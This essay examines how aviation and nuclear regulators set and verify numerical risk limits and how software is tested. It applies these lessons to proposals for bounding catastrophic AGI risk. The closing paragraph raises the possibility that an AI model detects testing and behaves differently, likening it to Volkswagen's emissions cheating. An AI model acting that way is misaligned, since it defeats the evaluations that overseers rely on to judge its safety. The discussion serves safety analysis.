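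A halt to AGI would be harder than the grounding because its supporters want developers to stop before the first accident and before anyone has diagnosed a fault. They want this because extinction would leave nobody to investigate it. The grounding was also less disruptive because airlines had other aircraft to fly.

Congress responded to the crashes with a law in 2020. The FAA's new guidance partly implements it by asking manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. Manufacturers should now verify that crews will recognize a warning, but they still don't have to estimate how often crews will respond incorrectly.

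### Do the calculations make aircraft safe?

Despite these failures, flying is very safe. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. If the average flight lasts two hours, that is about one per 12 million flight hours. Fatal accidents from all causes are now slightly rarer than the British regulators' limit for system failures alone. Safety varies a lot from year to year, though. In 2025, the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad and a collision over Washington between a regional jet and an army helicopter killed 305 people aboard the two airliners, more than the 244 who died on all airliners in 2024.

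By this estimate, airliners fly about 81 million hours a year. If they all had one catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit of one per billion flight hours, the chance of it happening somewhere in the world each year would be about 8%, roughly eight million times Russell's limit. People tolerate this because the accident would destroy only one aircraft.

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, doubts that the calculations explain the safety record. In his book *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that no test or analysis could establish in advance that a complex machine will fail as rarely as a jet does. Engineers have to judge whether a laboratory test resembles real flight, whether they have thought of every way to fail and whether their safeguards are independent. A small error in any of these judgements could introduce far more uncertainty than a figure like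 $10^{-9}$ allows. Yet airliners are that reliable, so their reliability must come from something other than these tests and analyses.

Downer's answer is that manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from service. A new airliner closely resembles its predecessors, which have flown for many millions of hours, so most of its unexpected dangers have already appeared in earlier aircraft. Investigators traced the 1954 crashes of the Comet, an early British jet, to metal fatigue in the pressurized cabin, and later designers knew to guard against it. In 1988, part of the roof tore off an old Aloha Airlines 737 in flight because many small cracks had joined up in a way that the standard analysis had not anticipated. Airlines and manufacturers then changed how they inspected and maintained ageing aircraft. On this account, engineers can trust their calculations for a new jet mainly because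 it differs so little from earlier ones.

The 737 MAX partly fits this argument, because the danger came from a new function, MCAS, whose behaviour no earlier 737 could have revealed. But it also shows a weakness in relying on slow change. Boeing was updating a 1960s design and wanted to spare airlines expensive retraining, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. A policy of making small changes protects passengers only if engineers can tell which changes are small, which requires some form of hazard analysis.

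The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, along with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not accept a calculated $10^{-9}$ as sufficient when experience suggests that the failure can happen. Used this way, the calculation is mostly a design tool, with which engineers can identify which combinations of faults dominate the risk and where another backup would be wasted. These comparisons can be useful even if every probability is wrong by a factor of ten.

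That defence is convincing as far as it goes, but much of Downer's point still stands. If the evidence that the method works is the service record, there is reason to trust it only for machines like those that built up the record. Regulators had devised the numbers for Concorde, a radical design, and its fleet had made only about 90,000 flights when a burst tyre led to a fire that destroyed one of the aircraft near Paris in 2000, killing 113 people. A single crash proves little about the underlying rate, but one in 90,000 flights is a far worse record than that of ordinary airliners.

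Europe plans to extend the limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Air taxi makers can draw the same kind of fault trees as airliner makers and may reach the same figure. If Downer is right, passengers should trust that figure much less than an airliner's until air taxis have flown for years, and engineers will learn some of what they need to know from air taxi accidents.

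## Nuclear reactors: limits on core damage

A reactor stays dangerous after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and may melt. Engineers call the estimated number of such accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) the core damage frequency. Such an accident may hurt nobody, because most reactors are inside a strong building, called the containment, that can keep the radioactive material in. Regulators also estimate how often a large amount escapes. The limits on these two events differ by a factor of 10 to 100, and people who quote "the" safety limit for reactors often confuse the two.

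For the first two decades of nuclear power, nobody had a method for calculating either frequency. American regulators instead imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and checked that the plant could still protect the public. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes that the regulators never directly asked how safe was safe enough.

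### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full calculation came in October 1975, in a study for the NRC known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. His team used probabilistic risk assessment, which computes the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that lead to it. Starting from a failure such as a burst pipe, they drew an "event tree" that branches according to whether each safeguard works. They used fault trees, like those for aircraft, to estimate the probability of each safeguard failing.

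Take a reactor that loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years and then depends on two diesel generators. If both generators fail on one such occasion in 1,000, and the crew then fails one time in five to restore power before the fuel overheats, this sequence damages the core with a frequency of

$$0.05 \times 0.001 \times 0.2 = 10^{-5} \text{ per year.}$$

The analysts do the same for every other sequence they can think of and add up the results.

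Rasmussen's team studied two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. They expected few of these accidents to kill many people. In the study's summary, they estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many.

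Critics objected, and the NRC asked a group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the study. The Lewis group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. The group also criticized how the study handled common-cause failures. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 attempts will both fail once in a million attempts if their failures are independent, and once in 1,000 if they always fail together. When Rasmussen's team didn't know which was closer to the truth, it often took the geometric mean, here about one in 32,000. The reviewers considered this arbitrary, but they liked the study's overall method and wanted the NRC to use it more.

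In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the second reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation escaped.

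Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident. They had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. As with the aircraft calculations, the ranking of dangers was useful even though nobody could trust the estimate of total risk.

### The goals of 1986

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry urged the agency to explain what level of safety it wanted. The agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, took on the job of drafting numbers. In 1976 the committee had already suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for an accident about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. Its 1980 trial goals included a much looser figure for a different event, one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years.

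The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency of core melts with great confidence, because of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, so it also proposed a limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release of radioactive material. This was a sensible response, but it works only where a second barrier is likely to survive the failure of the first.

Like the British aircraft regulators, the committee decided how many deaths to tolerate from a new technology by comparing it with a risk people already lived with. It used coal plants, whose pollution killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two.

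The NRC tried out a set of goals from 1983 and adopted its final policy in August 1986. Under that policy, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' other risks of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their other risks of dying of cancer. Americans' annual risk of accidental death was about five in 10,000, and their risk of death from cancer about two in 1,000. The goals therefore come to

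$$0.001 \times 5 \times 10^{-4} = 5 \times 10^{-7} \quad \text{and} \quad 0.001 \times 2 \times 10^{-3} = 2 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per year.}$$

The first applies to the average person within a mile of the plant and the second to people within ten miles.

The Commission dropped the core-melt figure of one in 10,000 from the final policy, but brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". In 1997 NRC staff added a guideline of one large early release per 100,000 reactor-years. A large early release is one that begins before the neighbours have had time to leave. The staff derived the guideline from the first health goal. At that frequency, a plant meets the goal as long as the average neighbour's chance of dying in such a release is below 5%, since $10^{-5} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-7}$.

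| Event | NRC figure per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 |
| Large release, early or late | 1 in 1 million |
| Cancer death of a given person within ten miles | 1 in 500,000 |
| Prompt death of a given person within a mile | 1 in 2 million |

### Benchmarks beside the rules

None of these figures is a condition of an American reactor's licence. Under the traditional rules, a company must show that its plant meets detailed engineering requirements. After a pipe break, for example, the emergency cooling must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), and the safety systems must work even if any one component fails. In 1990 the Commission decided that the results of risk assessments were still too uncertain to use as licensing standards. It also refused that year to hold new designs to a core damage figure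 of one in 100,000, although the manufacturers had already set themselves that goal.

The common claim that reactors must be shown to have a meltdown risk below one in a million is therefore wrong about the United States. The US figure for core damage is 100 times looser and isn't a requirement. Russell's starting point of one in 10 million is even further from the US figure. The NRC has a one-in-a-million guideline for large releases, but it never defined a large release. In 1993, after years of work on a definition, its staff concluded that any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals at that frequency, and they gave up. Reviewers of new designs still use the guideline until a plant is ready to load fuel, then switch to the figure for early releases.

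NRC staff use the numbers mainly to judge whether the rules as a whole are strict enough and whether to let a plant change its equipment or procedures. They also use them to decide when to stop asking for improvements. Once an existing plant has what the NRC considers adequate protection, the agency can order further changes only if they would substantially increase safety at a justified cost. Cutting the core damage frequency by at least one in 10,000 per year clearly counts as substantial. But if a plant's estimated frequency is already one in 20,000 per year, no improvement could cut it by that much, so the benchmark makes it harder for the staff to justify ordering one.

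Some other countries are stricter. Finland's regulator requires a new plant's mean core damage frequency, as calculated in a risk assessment, to be below one in 100,000 per year, and its frequency of large releases to be below one in 2 million per year. So a government can make such figures binding. The Finnish limit for core damage is still 100 times higher than the one in 10 million that Russell attributed to European plants.

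The NRC also compares mean estimates of accident frequency with its goals. Analysts give each input a range of possible values, calculate the resulting range of accident frequencies and take the average. The true frequency could well be higher than this average, even if the model is complete. Someone who wants AGI developers to prove an upper bound is therefore asking for more than reactor operators have to provide, and can't justify the demand by pointing to reactors alone. They also have to argue that extinction is so much worse than a meltdown that an estimate isn't good enough.

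### Figures for new reactors

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group recommends similar targets in its *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999). Existing plants should have less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, and new plants less than one per 100,000. Large releases that require a quick off-site response should be at least ten times rarer than core damage. These targets are advice to governments, which make their own rules.

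Manufacturers claim far lower risks. Westinghouse calculated about one core-damage accident per 2 million reactor-years for its AP1000, which relies on gravity and natural circulation to cool the core if the power fails. For the ESBWR, which nobody has built yet, GE Hitachi calculated about one per 60 million reactor-years, counting only faults that arise inside the plant at full power. By these calculations, some reactors meet the one-in-a-million standard, though American regulators never required it.

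But operating experience can't yet confirm such numbers. The first six AP1000s, four in China and two in the US state of Georgia, had run for less than 40 reactor-years by late 2026. With no core damage in that time, the rule of thumb from the skating pond gives an upper bound of $3/40$, or about 8% a year. Only the model supports the much lower estimate of one in 2 million.

The smaller the calculated risk, the more an omitted cause matters. If a model calculates a risk of one in 60 million but omits a cause with a frequency of one in a million, the true risk is about 60 times the calculated figure. Some omissions are deliberate. The NRC's 1983 trial policy excluded sabotage because the agency had no basis for measuring the risk.

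### A new route to a licence

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations to speed up reactor construction. Parts of the revision give calculated risk a bigger role. In March 2026 the Commission approved Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk assessment is central to Part 53, whereas it mostly supplements the older rules. The assessment must cover outside hazards and the effects of several reactor modules on one another. Companies can still choose the older rules.

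Part 53 has one fixed limit for the accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a person at the edge of the site must not receive more than 25 rem in two hours, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. For other accidents, applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, and the NRC has said that they don't have to show continuously that they are meeting the targets. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, complains in its analysis *Part 53* that the rule still contains no single definition of "safe enough". The NRC has since published a draft guide to the measures and targets that its staff would accept.

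Numbers have become more central to American reactor licensing, but the applicant now proposes them. This makes some sense for unfamiliar reactors that may not have a solid core to melt. It also makes the public's protection depend on how well the NRC's reviewers can challenge a company's choices, and the agency is losing experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". In November 2026 the NRC also moved to narrow the work of the advisory committee that had drafted the first goals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer be able to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections.

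Another proposal, from July 2026, concerns routine exposure to radiation. Plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limits, and the NRC wants to drop that principle. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC considered declaring a dose below which radiation is safe but found that the science didn't support one. It kept the model in which any extra dose adds some risk of cancer. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says the change makes the rules clearer without making them less safe. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that the change would let companies expose workers and the public to more radiation to save money.

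Lyman's point applies to any numerical limit. Once the risk is below the limit, operators have little reason to reduce it further unless they have a duty to do so where they reasonably can. A regulator who set a limit for AI would probably want to include that duty as well.

### Five melted cores

About 440 power reactors operate around the world. If each had a core damage frequency of exactly one in 10,000, there would be an accident somewhere every

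$$\frac{1}{440 \times 10^{-4}} \approx 23 \text{ years.}$$

The actual record is a little worse. Five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, that comes to

$$\frac{5}{20{,}000} = 2.5 \times 10^{-4},$$

or one per 4,000 reactor-years.

This doesn't show that the world's reactors have missed the benchmark, because three of the five reactors failed together at Fukushima. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives three, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. If the true frequency were one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect two in 20,000, and the chance of three or more would be about 32%. If it were one in a million, the chance of three or more would be about one in 760,000. Whatever manufacturers have calculated for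 new designs, the average accident frequency of the reactors operated so far was far above one in a million.

The count also depends on how much damage qualifies. Several early reactors had damage to a small part of their fuel, including Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, two French reactors at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980, and Bohunice A1 in Czechoslovakia in 1977. Adding these five would double the observed rate to one in 2,000. An engineer could reasonably leave them out, since some were experimental and none resembled a modern plant, but should then leave out their years of operation as well.

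Defenders of nuclear power say that the accident record comes from old reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design whose power could surge when its cooling water boiled, and it had no Western-style containment. Operators everywhere changed their training after Three Mile Island, and many plants bought portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. These are good reasons to expect fewer accidents, and no power reactor has had a core melt since 2011, a span of about 6,500 reactor-years. But even if the frequency were still one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, there would be a 52% chance of seeing none in that span. The record since 2011 is therefore too short to show whether reactors have become safer, and the case for improvement has to rest on engineering.

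### What the Fukushima models left out

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down as intended, and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned for a wave of less than six metres.

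Most of the generators and electrical switchboards were in basements, and the water disabled them together. At the first two reactors it also knocked out the batteries, leaving the crew in a dark control room without instruments. Cooling failed at all three reactors over the next few days, and their cores melted. One generator on higher ground survived, and the operators used it to keep two other reactors safe.

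In the event tree for the loss of the grid, both generators failed on one occasion in 1,000, and the sequence damaged the core once in 100,000 years. A wave that floods the whole plant once in 1,000 years would cut the power, disable the generators and prevent a quick repair, so it would lead to core damage nearly every time. The frequency of core damage from the wave would be about $10^{-3}$ per year, or 100 times that of the original sequence. An analyst who left out the wave could have excellent data on every component and still underestimate the frequency of core damage by a factor of about 100.

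The estimate of one wave in 1,000 years had evidence behind it, because geologists had found sand left far inland on that coast by an enormous tsunami in 869. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave at the plant could reach 15.7 metres, but the company treated this as hypothetical and asked outside experts to study it further. Japanese risk assessments at the time dealt mostly with faults inside the plant. Some people knew about the hazard but the calculation omitted it, which is in some ways more worrying than if nobody could have foreseen it.

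The accident also exposed a problem with measuring risk per reactor-year. This measure treats each reactor separately, but these three shared a coastline, a power failure and an exhausted crew. When one building exploded, the debris and radiation hampered work at the next. Copies of an AI system would share even more, because a flaw in one would be present in all of them.

Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, although more than 150,000 people left their homes. Under the NRC's goal for prompt deaths, the worst nuclear accident in 25 years would therefore count as zero. The NRC has no safety goal for contaminated land. Its staff pointed out this gap after Chernobyl. The Commission looked at the gap again after Fukushima, but in 2013 it chose only to update its guidance on counting economic costs.

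### Inspectors from other companies

The NRC's goals also leave out how well people run a plant. In 1987 the advisory committee wanted a separate goal for this because risk assessments mostly reflected a plant's design, but it couldn't say what the goal should be. The commissioners later agreed that good operation was vital to safety and that nobody could quantify it in the same way.

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other companies, to watch the operators at work and examine training and maintenance. INPO keeps each plant's grade confidential, but the heads of the other utilities learn who has done badly, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

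The average American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the NRC also tightened its rules in the same period, and utilities already had a reason to prevent shutdowns because they lose money whenever a reactor is idle.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Live Science, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies should follow the nuclear industry's example and regulate themselves. He calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another, because one reckless release can push the others to follow, and one serious accident could discredit them all. He still considers government regulation essential, but thinks the companies can act sooner.

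INPO's history supports the idea only in part. At Peach Bottom, one of the plants in Rasmussen's study, peer pressure worked only after the regulator had shown that it would close the plant. INPO had criticized the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the company's board, and the company's top executives left.

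Utilities could also share their mistakes with little commercial risk, because a reactor in Pennsylvania wasn't competing for customers with one in Georgia. AI companies compete for the same customers worldwide, and an inspector from a rival would see what they most want to hide. The companies could hire independent inspectors instead, but they would lose some of the expertise that made INPO's visits useful.

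AI companies could set up a body like INPO now, because its inspectors could tell a company that its staff ignore alarms or skip tests long before anyone knows how to calculate the chance of losing control of AGI. Even a good copy of INPO would not produce a risk figure, however. INPO also inspects reactors that already have a licence, and its inspections were never meant for deciding whether to switch on a new kind of machine.

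## Software in aircraft and reactors, and the limits of testing

Aircraft and reactor engineers calculate risk from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Aircraft and reactors also depend on software, the part most like AI, and nobody can look up the failure rate of a new program. Engineers can measure it by testing, but only if the limit they have to meet is fairly loose.

### Faults that every copy shares

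A valve fails because it cracks, corrodes or wears out, so engineers can run a hundred valves and measure how long they last. A program doesn't wear out. A programmer's mistake is there from the first day, and the program fails whenever it receives an input that triggers it. The probability that software fails in a given hour is therefore the probability that such an input arrives in that hour, so the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

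A backup can protect against a broken valve but not against a software bug, because a second copy of a program will fail on the same input as the first. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical guidance units, one as a backup. Both ran software written for the smaller Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, and a number in the program grew too large for the space the programmers had allowed. Both units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

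Engineers have tried to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reviewed the evidence for this method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The average version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one team's program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so another team's program is more likely to fail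 on it too.

Testing may not reveal how often the versions fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which joint failures are 1,000 times more frequent than they would be if the versions failed independently, yet engineers could test the system for 100 years and probably not see one.

### How long a clean test has to run

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of $p$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is about $e^{-pn}$. To bound the rate at $p$, we need a run long enough that a program this bad would have only a small chance $a$ of getting through it. Setting $e^{-pn} = a$ gives

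$$n = \frac{-\ln a}{p}.$$

For 99% confidence, $a$ is 0.01 and $-\ln a$ is about 4.6. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it without a failure for 4.6 billion hours, which would take about 525,000 years on one machine.

Butler and Finelli used a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 machines running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

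For 95% confidence, $-\ln a$ is about 3, which gives the skating warden's rule that $n$ trials without a failure bound the rate at about $3/n$. If an AI system passes 10,000 safety tests without a failure, the bound is therefore

$$\frac{3}{10{,}000} \approx \text{one failure in 3,300 tasks.}$$

A service that handled a million similar tasks a day could fail 300 times a day without exceeding that bound. This method cannot practically establish Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year, because doing so would take 300 million years without a catastrophe.

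Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after watching a program run. If she starts with no opinion about its reliability and sees it work for 1,000 hours, she should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, she must first see it work for a billion. She could test for less time if she already had good reason to trust the program, but then most of her confidence would come from that earlier trust. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours can give the program an even chance of lasting a million only if she gave it those odds before the test began.

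A developer's record might justify earlier trust. Suppose a company has used the same method for ten products and all of them proved extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product succeeds at $(n+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ successes out of $n$, for an observer who started with no opinion of the method. After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. They consider even this optimistic, because the next product is never quite like the earlier ones. The same calculation would apply to an AI company that cited ten harmless releases as evidence for the eleventh.

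Developers also fix the faults they find during testing, so the failure rate should fall. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement for a real program, which failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Common faults show up early, and the rarer ones take longer and longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

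### The software at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a reactor on England's east coast that started up in 1995, shows what regulators can do within these limits. Its primary protection system is a computer that reads the plant's sensors, shuts the reactor down if something goes wrong and keeps it safe afterwards. A British government study group described it in detail (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*). The program has about 100,000 lines of code, plus a similar amount of configuration data.

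The reactor's safety case required this system to fail no more than once in every 1,000 emergencies, a modest enough target to confirm by testing. By the formula above, 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure give 99% confidence. Each simulation took about five minutes, so one machine could finish them in 16 days. Showing a rate of one failure in 10 million the same way would take more than 400 years.

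A second protection system, made of hard-wired electronics with no software, stands beside the computer. The safety case needed it to fail no more than once in 10,000 emergencies. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the computer was to protect against all faults and the simpler system only against the likelier ones. The reasoning is easiest to see with invented frequencies. If a fault happens once a year, the chance that both systems fail to stop it is

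$$1 \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7} \text{ per year.}$$

If another fault happens only once in 10,000 years, the computer alone can reach the same figure. The engineers had designed the plant so that the software didn't need to be extremely reliable, so they never had to show that it was.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems fail independently. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that the argument at Sizewell relied on the backup being simple hardware. Despite a lot of research, it is still unclear whether anyone can justify the same multiplication for two complex computer systems. Daly and Orme (1992) found in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that common-cause failures, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability they could claim for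 each system.

ONR now treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the best justifiable claim for a single computer-based safety system. Unless the operator makes a strong case, inspectors should accept nothing better than about three failures in ten demands. A company that wants to claim better than one in 10,000 for a dangerous plant should normally add a simple hardware system. Littlewood and colleagues report that the French state utility persuaded its regulator's technical advisers that nobody could produce a meaningful reliability figure for safety software. The French instead assessed how engineers had designed and tested the program, and also wanted a separate backup system for the more frequent faults.

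### What DO-178C asks for

Aviation regulators don't ask for a software failure rate either. They normally expect manufacturers to follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and Europe adopted under another name. Engineers first decide how bad a software failure would be. If it could cause a catastrophe, the software is Level A and has to meet 71 objectives. Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, has to meet 26, and Level E software, whose failure would not affect safety, has none to meet.

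Most of the objectives concern how people write and check the program. Engineers must trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests, so that the code meets every requirement and includes nothing without a purpose. At Level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program deploys the brakes when the aircraft is on the ground *and* the pilot has armed them, the engineers must test each case where only one of these is true. Someone other than the author must do many of the checks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, when the FAA used the previous edition, DO-178B, it treated a fault in a program as a sign of a gap in the process, and expected the company to close the gap as well as correct the code.

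The flight control limit of one failure in a billion hours ($10^{-9}$ per hour) applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, whose probability engineers calculate from the failure rates of hardware. Software is given a level instead, and reaching Level A doesn't give a program a failure rate. Some AI papers give the impression that DO-178 certifies software to the $10^{-9}$ limit. *Bounding the Black Box* moves directly from the standard to the limit, and concludes that aviation has proved that complex systems can meet verifiable numerical thresholds. Littlewood and Strigini had already noted in 1993 that the aircraft figure excludes software faults. DO-178 offers no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes it.

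The same AI paper says that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. This record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. In the 737 MAX crashes, the MCAS software did what its designers had specified, and the specification was dangerous. Neither checking code against its requirements nor mathematically proving it correct can protect passengers from a bad requirement.

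Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable for aviation to exempt software from numerical requirements that the rest of the system has to meet. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases but not in all, so standards are unlikely to require them to. A company that merely follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce the risk. This criticism is fair where the required figure is as modest as Sizewell's. At one in a billion, leaving the figure out seems more honest than inventing one. Aviation's software record, though widely admired, therefore gives AI developers no precedent for proving that a complex program meets a tiny failure rate before people use it.

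### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C is poorly suited to machine learning. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it serves, but they can't do this for any one of the millions of numerical weights in a neural network. Testing every line doesn't help much, since processing a single camera image may run nearly all the code that applies the weights.

As of early 2026, neither European nor American regulators had finished rules for machine learning in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in 2024 for systems that assist a person or work alongside one. It covers networks trained on a fixed dataset before entering service, and excludes systems that learn by trial and error, keep learning in flight, or act without human oversight. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications that build on this guidance, and it took comments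 until February 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that have stopped learning from those that continue to learn in service. The agency plans to gain experience with lower-risk uses before moving on to more critical ones. Neither agency's plan includes a way to approve a general-purpose language model to fly an airliner.

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a statistical method for filling the gap. A regulator sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. Testers then make many copies of an input, such as an image, each with small random changes, and record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. They fit a bell curve to these scores, rescaling them first if necessary, and use it to calculate the probability that a score would cross a chosen danger threshold. This takes far fewer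 tests than waiting for failures, and on small networks of about 300 neurons the results differed by less than 1% from an exact calculation.

The saving comes from assuming that the bell curve still holds far out in the tail, where the testers have seen no cases. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of step, because a model that works for fairly common failures may be badly wrong about very rare ones. The paper acknowledges that the bell curve doesn't suit every kind of input, and its certificate excludes deliberate attacks and disturbances outside the stated range. Such a certificate could be useful for a braking system that has to recognize obstacles, but it would provide little information about what a general AI system does when somebody gives it a new kind of job.

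### What is harder for general AI

AI is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run a million copies of a model at once. Together they would complete 4.6 billion hours in a little over six months, but making those hours resemble real use is harder than accumulating them.

Under ONR's conditions for a valid statistical test, testers must draw their cases at random from the situations the system will meet, in proportion to how often each occurs. The outcome of one test must not affect another, and every test must start with the system in the same state. Somebody must also be able to judge reliably whether the system passed. Sizewell's engineers could meet these conditions because they knew which emergencies a reactor can have and roughly how often to expect each.

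Nobody has such a list for general AI. Testing every possible input is infeasible even for simple machines. Littlewood and colleagues imagine a program that reads 50 sensors with 100 possible values each, which gives $10^{100}$ combinations. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has as many possible prompts of just 20 fragments. Testers therefore have to sample, but users keep finding new uses, and an AI agent changes its own situation as it works. Even trivial changes to a prompt's format made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time, according to research cited in *Bounding the Black Box*. For loss of control, the cases that matter most may involve abilities or opportunities that no earlier system had, so any sample of past use would miss them.

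AI developers also replace their models every few months. After each change, the old test hours count only to the extent that the developer can show the change did no harm, and retraining can alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways. By the time the million copies finished six months of testing, the company would probably want to release a different model. A regulator could require it to keep the old one until the tests were complete, but the industry would then move much more slowly than it does today.

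A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as ordinary software can. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but an AI model could acquire it in training without anyone intending it.

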